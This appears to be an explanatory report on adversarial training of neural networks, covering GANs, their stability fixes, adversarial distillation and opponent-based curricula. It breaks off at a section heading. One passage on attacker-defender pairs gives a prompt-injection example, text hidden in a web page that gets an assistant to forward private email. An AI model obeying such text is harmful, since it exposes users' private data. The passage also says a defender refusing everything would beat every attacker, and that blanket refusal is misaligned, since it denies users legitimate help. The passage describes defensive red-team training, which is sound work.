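# Training an AI system against an adversarial second network

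## What does it mean to train one network against another?

Most neural networks learn from a fixed set of examples or a fixed way of scoring answers. In adversarial training, broadly defined, a second network supplies some of the examples or scores, and its goal is to oppose or test the first. One network may forge pictures while the other detects forgeries. One may write mathematics problems for the other to solve, or search for inputs that make the other misbehave. Researchers have tried this with neural networks since about 1990, and with simpler programs since the 1950s. In this report, the *primary model* is the network that the training is meant to improve, and the *partner* is the other network.

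### Losses, rewards and games

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a picture or text and produces numbers that represent a label, a new picture or the next word. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far an output is from what the trainers wanted. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a network has a single weight w and the loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 5 the loss is 4 and the slope is also 4. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from w gives 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. Real training repeats this step many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at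 once.

Often nobody can write down the right output in advance. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, which is a score for what the model did, such as 1 for a won game or a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

When two networks train against each other, the loss or reward of each depends on the other's weights. In the example above, the 3 would change after every step in response to the change in w. Game theory is the natural way to describe this. For example, suppose a forger can print tens or twenties, and an inspector has time to check only one of the two. In each cell, the forger's payoff comes first.

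| | Inspector checks tens | Inspector checks twenties |
|---|---|---|
| **Forger prints tens** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Forger prints twenties** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

This is a zero-sum game: the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by switching. The equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds. If the forger printed tens 70% of the time, an inspector who always checked tens would gain 0.4 a round on average.

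Two features of this toy game carry over to networks. First, players who only respond to each other's last move never reach the equilibrium. The forger prints tens, the inspector checks tens, the forger switches to twenties, the inspector follows, and the cycle repeats. Second, the score is a poor measure of skill, because two novices can average zero against each other, and so can two experts. In a training run, the networks can therefore keep changing without making progress, or the scores can stay flat while both networks improve.

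### Three kinds of pair

The *generator* turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The *discriminator* sees both real and generated samples and is trained to estimate how likely each is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gave this pair its usual name, the generative adversarial network or GAN, and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator never sees a real picture. It learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change for the picture to pass as more real. *Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* (2025) describes this as using an additional network to learn the loss function. The description is apt because nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph", and the discriminator learns a rough one.

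The generator is usually the primary model, though the roles can be reversed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SPC in which a "sneaky generator" tries to fool a critic, and the researchers want to improve the critic.

A *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver*, the primary model, attempts them. The proposer may start from a bare instruction or a stock of documents, and it learns about the solver through its own reward, which depends on how the solver did. If the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could win with impossible or garbled tasks, which would teach the solver nothing. Designers therefore tend to reward tasks that the solver gets right some of the time, which gives the solver problems near the edge of its ability. The game is then no longer zero-sum. Yu and colleagues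 classify proposer and solver as "collaborative" co-evolution and keep "adversarial" for generator and discriminator. But the categories overlap. Their adversarial group includes SSR, which plants bugs in code to provide training in repairing them, and planting a bug is also a way of proposing a task.

An *attacker* writes inputs meant to make the primary model, the *defender*, fail in a particular way. For example, an input might be a line of text hidden in a web page that gets an assistant to forward private email (a prompt injection). The attacker receives the defender's response, or sometimes only whether the attack worked, and gets a reward when the defender fails in the intended way. The defender gets inputs that it currently handles badly and a reward for handling them well. It also needs ordinary requests during training, because a model that refused everything would beat every attacker.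 GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained its models against in 2026, is one such attacker.

Only the generator in this list learns from its partner's gradient. Solvers and defenders are mostly language models, which produce separate words, and a word can't be changed by the small amounts a gradient calls for. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that their method could not model discrete data for this reason. Pairs of language models mostly use reinforcement learning instead, where each side sees the other's output and a score.

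### Which network learns, and when

An opponent that never changes takes the least compute, but the primary model soon has nothing left to learn from it. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique, trains a model to tell real data from a fixed source of random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that learning slows dramatically once the model gets even a small subset of the variables roughly right.

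In alternating training, one network stays frozen while the other learns, and then they swap, which lets each catch up with the other. The rounds can be long. For example, an attacker can train against the current defender until it stops improving, and the defender then trains on the resulting attacks before the next round begins. Co-training updates both networks during the same run, so each faces a changing opponent. The GAN of 2014 was co-trained, with one small update of the discriminator followed by one of the generator. Perfecting the discriminator before every generator step would have taken too much computation. On a finite set of pictures, it would also have made the discriminator overfit, or learn the quirks of those particular pictures.

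Even so, a second network makes training harder. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow recalls colleagues objecting that training one network was hard enough without training another in its inner loop. He calls the objection fair and thinks the difficulty explains much of why GANs no longer lead in image generation.

A single network can also play both roles, which is a form of self-play. The term also covers play against past versions of oneself or against other models in training. A language model can write problems under one instruction and solve them under another, as the system AZR does. This leaves only one set of weights to store and update, and what the model learns in one role may help it in the other. But every update made for one role also changes the other, and both roles have the same blind spots, so a model that misunderstands some type of problem is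 unlikely to pose it well. Yu and colleagues conclude that single-model systems favour efficiency, while a second agent brings in outside signals that break "echo chambers". They base this on their reading of a scattered literature, without a controlled comparison.

### From checkers to counterfeiters

The first well-known program to learn against an opponent of its own played checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it, given 8 or 10 hours of machine play. According to the encyclopedia entry *Samuel’s Checkers Player*, the program was the first successful use of what is now called reinforcement learning.

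Samuel's program had no neural network. It judged a position by the balance of pieces plus a weighted sum of 16 features from a list of 38. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, which gave Alpha a stronger opponent for the next game. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of weights.

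In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was fast but erratic. Samuel attributed this partly to bad play by Beta, which taught Alpha the wrong lessons, a problem that has troubled the method ever since. When Beta blundered, Alpha's position improved, and Alpha's weights shifted as though its earlier evaluation had been too low. Samuel made the weights change less when a position turned out better than Alpha had predicted, and had Beta adopt Alpha's weights only after Alpha won a majority of games. Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing the two series strictly, partly because a programming error had switched off Beta's upgrades for some of the tests. He also expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on, much as the score stays flat in the forger's game.

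Three decades later, Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich introduced pairs of neural networks with opposed goals. In his *artificial curiosity* of 1990, one network produces outputs and a second predicts their effects. The second is trained to minimize its prediction error and the first to maximize it, so the first learns to produce outputs whose effects the second cannot yet predict. In his *predictability minimization*, from the following year, an encoder turns data into a short code, and a predictor is trained to guess each number in the code from the others. The encoder is trained to make the numbers hard to guess, which tends to make them carry separate pieces of information.

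How much of the GAN was already there is a matter of long dispute. The preprint of June 2014 did not mention predictability minimization. The reviews published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, include one whose writer asked whether the new method should perhaps be called "inverse PM": the old one turned data into statistically independent numbers, and the new one turned independent random numbers into data. In reply, the paper's authors remarked that nearly all engineering involves some competition between forces. The published version by Goodfellow and colleagues called predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work and listed three differences:

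- Competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, whereas in the older method it is an extra pressure on a network that is learning some other task.
- A GAN's generator hands its partner a whole picture as input, whereas the older method compares two single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises, whereas the older method is an ordinary minimisation.

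Schmidhuber (2019) rejected the last of these because his encoder maximises the function that his predictor minimises. He also argued that GANs are an application of artificial curiosity in which the "effect" of an output is 1 if it belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

Schmidhuber seems to be right about minimax. The GAN's defenders would be odd to insist on that test anyway, because the 2014 paper itself suggests training the generator on a goal that is not the exact opposite of the discriminator's. His larger claim is less convincing. A generated photograph will almost never be identical to one in the set, so a discriminator that learned only from the generator's outputs would receive only zeros. It has to be shown the real photographs as well. The dates are not in much doubt. In the 2026 commentary *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier dates the technical report to February and November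 1990 and the first peer-reviewed paper to August 1991. Schmidhuber therefore had the general idea of opposed networks more than twenty years before the GAN paper, but the method that made it a practical way to generate images dates from 2014. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, honoured the GAN paper for its influence, which is a separate matter from priority.

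### The other "adversarial training"

Many papers use "adversarial training" more narrowly, to mean generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to give the correct answer to them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, such as a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds a pattern too faint for humans to notice. Taking gradient steps on the pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed produces the pattern. The broad sense was also in use by 2016, when Goodfellow presented *Introduction to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, 2016) at a workshop called "Adversarial Training".

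In both senses, one side looks for the other's errors and the other side removes them. In the narrow sense, the opponent is a search procedure that learns nothing from one input to the next. Replacing that search with a network that learns which attacks work produces an attacker and defender pair, which keeps the purpose of the narrow sense and adds the second learner of the broad one.

Adversarial examples also matter for GANs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that one can make a classifier confidently identify an object in a picture that has none of the features a person would look for. Because a discriminator is also a classifier, they inferred that GAN training might be inefficient, since a generator can learn to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real without making them look any more real to a person.

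## How do a generator and a discriminator teach each other?

Both networks in a GAN train on the same formula and push its value in opposite directions. Write D(x) for the probability that the discriminator gives to sample x being real. The value of the game is then

V = (average of log D(x) over real samples) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples)

The logarithms are natural, and neither term can rise above zero. The discriminator raises V by giving real samples a probability near 1 and generated samples a probability near 0. The generator does not affect the first term, but it lowers the second by producing samples that the discriminator rates as probably real.

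The networks train in alternating steps. The discriminator's step raises V on a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and the generator's step then lowers V on a new batch.

### The distance that the game measures

Suppose for a moment that the discriminator is as good as it can be. If x has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generator's output, the part of V that depends on D(x) is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the slope of this to zero gives the best possible output:

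D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

An output of 0.5 means the generator produces x exactly as often as it should. A higher output means it produces x too rarely, and a lower output means it produces x too often.

For example, suppose there are only two outcomes. Real data give outcome 1 with probability 0.8 and outcome 0 with probability 0.2, while the generator gives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.667 for outcome 1 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for outcome 0, so

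V = 0.8 log 0.667 + 0.2 log 0.25 + 0.4 log 0.333 + 0.6 log 0.75 ≈ −1.214

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 (about −1.386) plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the data and the generator. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6 and outcome 0 a probability of 0.4. The comparison divides the distribution's probability for each outcome by the average's, takes the logarithm, and averages the logarithms using the distribution's own probabilities as weights. The result is 0.092 for the data and 0.081 for the generator. The divergence is their mean, 0.086 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

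As the generator's probabilities approach those of the data, the divergence falls to zero:

| Generator's probability of outcome 1 | Best D(1) | Best D(0) | V | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.25 | −1.214 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −1.338 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A generator that minimises V against the best discriminator must therefore copy the data's distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than guess. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) rightly calls this an idealised setting. The proof assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal after every change in the generator. It also assumes that the generator's probabilities, like those in the first column of the table, can be changed directly. A real generator can only change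 its weights, and each weight affects the probabilities of many pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee does not cover this case and pointed to how well neural networks perform in practice.

### Why a gradient teaches more than a mark

A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. The gradient of the discriminator's score contains a slope for each of them, which shows how the score would change if that number changed slightly. Computing the gradient takes about as much work as computing the score. If the generator received only the score, whether as "real" or "fake" or as an exact probability, it would have to try many variations of the picture to find out which numbers to change. Suppose the discriminator gives a picture of a bedroom a 0.2 probability of being real because the window frame is crooked. The slopes will tend to be steepest for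 the pixels around the frame, and their signs show which pixels should get lighter and which darker. The chain rule then converts these slopes into slopes for the generator's weights.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this training as a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes the gradient of the reward function as well as the reward. He adds that the discriminator is in a sense "more like a teacher", because it estimates how far the generator's probabilities are from those of the data and makes that estimate freely available to the generator.

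The gradient is only valid for small changes to a sample and for the discriminator as it currently is. If the discriminator's output is flat around a sample, the gradient is zero, however bad the sample is.

### When the discriminator is too good

In practice, training the discriminator to its best before every generator step makes the generator's updates worse, although the theorem suggests doing this to make V an accurate measure of the divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the longest-trained generator, whose samples were remarkably good. During 4,000 steps of this training,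 the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

Their explanation is geometric. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture made of 12,288 numbers can reach only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures, and real photographs probably lie on thin sheets too. Two such sheets may cross, but they almost never coincide, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly while staying flat at almost every point of both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the sheets are, and gives the generator no direction in which to improve. This problem doesn't appear in the example with two outcomes because the data and the generator can both produce either outcome.

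Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen the gradient fade early in training, when bad samples are easy to reject. They suggested that the generator maximise log D(x) instead of minimising log(1 − D(x)), which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The discriminator computes a raw score for each sample and converts it into a probability. If that probability is 0.001 for a generated sample, the slope of the old loss with respect to the raw score is only 0.001 in size, while the slope of the new loss is 0.999.

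This removes one problem but adds another. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with the new loss, the gradients grew as the discriminator improved, but they also became noisier, and the resulting updates made the samples clearly worse. They also worked out that, when the discriminator is at its best, the new loss heavily penalizes pictures that look fake but barely penalizes leaving out whole kinds of picture.

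### Mode collapse and cycling

A mode is a common kind of sample in the data, such as one breed in a collection of dog photographs. A generator that leaves modes out has partly collapsed. Goodfellow writes that complete collapse to a single output is rare, but that many GANs produce pictures with the same colours, or several views of the same dog.

The example with two outcomes shows how this can happen. The discriminator rates outcome 1 at 0.667 and outcome 0 at 0.25. If these ratings stayed fixed, the generator would do best to produce outcome 1 every time, which overshoots the correct share of 0.8. The best discriminator against that generator rates outcome 1 at 0.444 and outcome 0 at 1, because only the real data now contain outcome 0. The generator would then do best to produce outcome 0 every time, and to switch back to outcome 1 after the discriminator's next update.

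The generator is meant to choose a whole distribution that accounts for the discriminator's response, but a collapsing generator responds to the discriminator as if it were fixed. Goodfellow points out that gradient steps do not clearly favour either order of play. One remedy, unrolled GANs, accounts for the discriminator's response by computing the generator's gradient through several of the discriminator's future updates. Ten or fewer such updates noticeably reduced the loss of modes, though at the time nobody had scaled the method up to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

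Arjovsky and Bottou think that GANs drop modes because the loss penalizes omissions only lightly. Goodfellow doubts that the loss is the main cause, because GANs still collapse with a loss that approximates maximum likelihood, which penalizes omissions heavily, and they often keep fewer modes than their loss would favour. His evidence seems stronger, since changing the loss should have fixed the problem if the loss were the main cause. A loss that penalizes omissions lightly may still make the problem worse.

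In a simpler example of this cycling, one player chooses x to minimise the product xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so with steps of 0.1 the players move from (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x). Starting from (1, 0), they go to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005, which compounds to about 1.64 over 100 steps. Each player always moves in the direction that would help if the other stood still, but together they spiral outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

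*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) showed that a minimal GAN behaves this way. All its real data sit at zero, its generator always outputs the number x, and its discriminator has a single weight, y, which is the slope of its score. With the simplest choice of loss, the game's objective is xy. When the generator reaches the data at x = 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator out on the other side. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats.

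### Changing the distance, then the slope

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a distance that keeps shrinking as two separate distributions approach each other. This Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work, in mass times distance, needed to reshape one pile into the other. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated samples on a parallel line at distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shows whether the generated samples are getting closer to the real data, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero.

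A critic replaces the discriminator to estimate this distance. It gives each picture a score instead of a probability, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated pictures. The critic could widen the gap without limit by multiplying all its scores, so its slope must stay within a fixed bound. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the bound by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. The critic's slope doesn't vanish as the critic improves, so it can be trained close to its best, and they used five critic steps for each generator step. The critic's loss also tracked picture quality, which an ordinary GAN's loss does not.

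In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) replaced the clipping with a gradient penalty. They measured the critic's slope at random points on the lines between real and generated pictures, and added a penalty wherever it differed from 1. They then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small ImageNet pictures with this method and with the standard GAN loss. They counted a design as successful if its Inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied pictures, was above 5. Of the 200 designs, 147 succeeded only with the penalty, 42 with both methods, 11 with neither and none only with the standard loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new method took more clock time than a DCGAN, but its score was steadier at the end.

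However, neither Wasserstein method reliably converges in the minimal GAN if the critic gets a fixed number of steps per round. Mescheder and colleagues traced this to the discriminator's slope at the equilibrium. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, because any slope pushes the generator away again, but a penalty that aims for a slope of 1 keeps it from becoming flat. They instead penalised any slope, either on real samples (R1) or on generated ones (R2). In the game xy, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of y² from the second player's payoff. Subtracting y²/2, with the same start at (1, 0) and the same steps of 0.1, brings the distance from equilibrium below 0.01 after 100 steps, whereas it grew to 1.64 without the penalty.

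Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for GANs in general, training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and some regularity conditions hold. In their experiments, R1 gave stable training on all thousand classes of ImageNet, while training without it soon led to mode collapse. They left open why the Wasserstein method with a gradient penalty works well in practice despite failing their test.

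### R3GAN

By the early 2020s, leading image GANs such as StyleGAN2 had accumulated many small tricks that kept training stable or samples varied. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed these tricks and built a simpler system, R3GAN, around one loss with two parts.

The first part deals with mode collapse. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real samples from generated ones, so a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single dividing line. R3GAN uses the relativistic loss, an earlier idea in which the discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one and training depends on the difference between their scores. This keeps a dividing line near every real sample, so the generator can't ignore any of them. The second part applies R1 and R2 together. R1 alone satisfies the convergence proof, but the proof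 only holds near the equilibrium, and the generator is far from it early in training.

On StackedMNIST, a set of pictures with 1,000 equally common modes, training with the R1 penalty alone diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator covered 693 modes under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. The second penalty therefore prevents divergence and the relativistic loss prevents missed modes, at least on this small problem.

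For photographs, researchers usually report the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares statistics of real and generated pictures as represented by an image classifier. Lower is better. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 on FFHQ, a set of photographs of faces, under a fixed training budget. Removing its tricks raised the score to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. More modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. The loss therefore probably helped mainly by making training stable enough for those designs.

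With full training, R3GAN obtained these scores:

| Pictures | R3GAN, one pass | A comparison from the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | StyleGAN2, one pass: 3.78 |
| FFHQ faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | EDM, a diffusion model, 79 passes: 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | StyleGAN2 with data augmentation, one pass: 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | DDPM-IP, a diffusion model, 1,000 passes: 2.87 |
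| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | EDM, 79 passes: 2.23 |

An older GAN, StyleGAN-XL, has lower FID scores on several of these sets. But its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a classifier too, so its scores may overstate the quality of its images. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, R3GAN's samples were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, with a recall (the share of the real variety that the samples cover) of 0.59 compared with about 0.63. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on making pictures from text descriptions, which are the main uses of image generators today.

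### Fewer steps for diffusion models

Diffusion models replaced GANs as the leading image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the trainers have deliberately added to pictures. The right answer for each training example is known in advance, so there is no opponent and the target does not change during training. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists stable training and broad coverage of modes among the advantages of diffusion models over adversarial training. However, generating an image takes more computation. A GAN needs one pass, while a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, running a large network at every step. An influential early version took 1,000 steps, and better methods take tens.

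GANs trained from scratch have kept improving. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reported an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, compared with 3.43 for the best earlier one-step result in its comparison. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), which used a different one-step method, reached 1.29 on the same test and beat most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compared generators using 14 image encoders instead of FID's single classifier. On its scale, a fresh set of real photographs scores about 1. Its own one-step model scored 1.30 and the best previously released generator about 2.05, so images from a generator with a very low FID can still differ visibly from real pictures.

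Adversarial losses are now used mainly to shorten the generation process of diffusion models. In adversarial distillation, a trained diffusion model is the teacher, and a student, usually starting from a copy of the teacher's weights, learns to produce a finished picture in one or a few steps. A discriminator compares the student's pictures with real ones or with the teacher's. The discriminator helps because many pictures could fit the same starting noise when a model takes one large step. A student that only minimised its average error would tend to blend them into a blur, which a discriminator easily detects as fake.

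Distillation makes generation faster but adds to the total amount of training, because it can begin only after the diffusion model is fully trained. The extra training is worthwhile for a service that generates millions of pictures, but faster generation is not evidence that an opponent helps a network learn sooner.

Until recently the adversarial loss mostly assisted other distillation losses, because on its own it was unstable in large text-to-image models and the pictures followed their descriptions poorly. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) suspected that the discriminator's design caused these problems. Their discriminator judges each picture from a random mixing of features extracted by a frozen, pretrained image encoder. When the mixing stayed fixed, the pictures improved quickly and then slowly got worse, although the discriminator still separated real from generated pictures by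 a wide margin. Replacing the mixing with a new random one cut that margin from about 5.0 to about zero. The two networks had adapted to each other under one particular mixing, and the discriminator's skill did not carry over to any other.

ROAD draws a new mixing at regular intervals, every 5,000 steps in the diagnostic runs, and applies the R1 penalty to each of the discriminator's many outputs. With a single adversarial loss, it reached an FID of 11.03 for a one-step version of SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, and 13.73 for a one-step version of SD3.5-M. Both scores are better than those of the multi-step teachers. On SDXL, it matched the best score of DMD2, a rival distillation method, with less than a ninth of the GPU training time. This reduction is only relative to another distillation method, and both methods start from a finished diffusion model.

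Video has followed a similar path. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces it from early video GANs to APT, which fine-tunes a diffusion model with an adversarial loss to generate video from text in one step, and AAPT, which produces one compressed frame per pass for real-time streaming. The old failures have also returned. *AAD-1* (2026) identifies unstable training and "motion collapse" as the main problems of one-step models that generate video frame by frame. It addresses them with a discriminator that judges the whole clip at once and a warm-up on a distribution-matching loss before adversarial training. The resulting model scored highest among one-step models of this kind on VBench, a standard video benchmark.

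## Does an opponent make learning faster?

"Faster" has at least four meanings in this literature, and an opponent can help with one while making another worse:

- **Fewer labelled examples.** The model needs fewer answers or scores from people or other outside sources.
- **Fewer training steps.** The model reaches the same score after fewer updates.
- **Less total compute.** The whole run, including the partner, takes fewer arithmetic operations or GPU-hours.
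- **Less human work.** People spend less time writing tasks, designing simulated environments or tuning the training.

One-shot RLVR, a method that Yu and colleagues describe, shows that a large saving in labels need not mean a similar saving in compute. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning on a single problem and does about as well as training on 7,500 problems. It has no opponent, and it saves nearly all the labels, but the model practises that one problem over and over.

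### The break-even rule

Let c be the compute for one training step of the primary model, and p the compute that the partner adds to each step. Then

speed-up = (steps alone × c) / (steps with partner × (c + p))

Training with an opponent saves compute only if the speed-up, which is the compute needed to train alone divided by the compute needed with the opponent, is above 1. If the opponent uses as much compute per step as the model, it must cut the number of steps by more than half. For example, suppose a model needs 100,000 steps alone and 60,000 with such an opponent. The speed-up is 100,000 / (60,000 × 2), or about 0.83, so the run takes 40% fewer steps but uses 20% more compute.

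| Partner's cost per step | Steps must fall by more than |
|---|---|
| a quarter of c | 20% |
| half of c | 33% |
| equal to c | 50% |
| twice c | 67% |

The overhead p includes any work that the primary model does only for the partner, which is easy to overlook. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a proposer-solver system for long tasks, the solver attempts each proposed task eight times just to estimate how hard it is, because the proposer's reward depends on that estimate.

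The rule also assumes that both runs can reach the same score. If the model levels off below that score when it trains alone, no number of steps is enough, and the useful measure is how high the model scores when it trains with the partner.

### Why an opponent might help, and why it might not

An opponent can supply examples near the limit of what the model can do. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem and gets a reward of 1 or 0 for each. Many reinforcement learning methods compare the attempts at a problem with one another, so the model learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts 92% of the time, and learn nothing from them. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight rewards are the same less than 1% of the time. As the model improves, more of the problems in a fixed set become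 too easy, but an opponent can keep replacing them with harder ones.

Such problems can also come from an existing stock, and Yu and colleagues list several methods for picking them. RORL and SPEED-RL estimate how often the model solves each problem and favour those of moderate difficulty. GRESO skips problems on which the model's attempts are likely to all get the same reward. The case for a partner is therefore strongest when suitable problems have run out or never existed.

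An opponent can also give the system more information per example, as a GAN's discriminator does through its gradient. Most pairs of language models don't get this benefit.

An opponent can also slow learning in two ways. It may set tasks that the model always fails, which are as uninformative as tasks that it always passes. The opponent also changes during training, so the model may spend its steps cycling through the same strategies without improving, like the forger and the inspector.

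### Evolving the tests along with the solutions

In 1990, researchers were already trying to save computation by using an opponent, though without neural networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap operations that puts any input in order. For 16 inputs, the best hand-designed network had 60 operations, down from earlier records of 65, 63 and 62. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), a program evolved 65,536 candidate networks at once. In each generation, it tested them on sample inputs, kept the better half and bred the next generation from those. Its best network had 65 operations.

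Hillis noticed that the program was wasting much of its computation. After a few generations, nearly all the surviving networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from better ones. The population also got stuck on decent solutions that no small change could improve. He therefore evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When a flaw became common among the networks, parasites evolved to exploit it, which kept the population from getting stuck. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 operations.

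The parasites also reduced the compute needed for each generation, because a few well-chosen tests were enough. This lowered c in the break-even rule. It is about the best case one could hope for, and it depends on testing taking up a large share of the compute. Hillis wrote that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gave no timings. He also ran some of the runs with parasites for tens of thousands of generations, compared with at most 5,000 for those without. The experiment is good evidence that opponents helped the search escape dead ends, but weaker evidence about how much compute they saved.

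*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) returned to sorting networks and addressed "disengagement", in which one side gets so far ahead that scores no longer distinguish between members of the other. Its results suggest that making the opponents, or parasites, less virulent can help.

### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), an opponent helps a model explore an environment in which rewards are rare. Two networks, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice does something, such as walking to a switch and turning on a light, and then hands over to Bob, who must either undo it or repeat it from the start. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

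Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)  Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time left in the episode. In an episode of 80 steps, a task that took Alice 10 steps and defeats Bob earns her 70 − 10 = 60 (taking γ as 1). A task that took her 30 steps and defeats him earns only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice thus does best by finding the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, and she has to carry it out herself, which rules out most impossible tasks.

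Bob then learned the real task, such as reaching a flag in a maze, in far fewer episodes than an agent without self-play. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted only episodes of the real task and treated self-play as "free", since it uses no outside reward. Their measure of speed is therefore closest to counting labels. Including self-play would make little difference for most tasks, where it made up 1% to 20% of the training. In one experiment with a simulated swimming worm, however, it made up 75% of the steps. There were three steps of self-play for each step on the real task, so the real-task steps had to fall by more than 75% for the total to fall.

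Bob did much worse when Alice acted at random, so her learning mattered. But in a simple hallway, a bonus for visiting rarely seen places worked about as well as Alice did, without a second network. Self-play did beat a bonus of this kind on a task in the strategy game StarCraft. The benefit also depended on Alice's tasks resembling the real one, and it shrank when the maze was set up so that self-play taught Bob the wrong habit with the light switch.

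### An adversary that builds mazes

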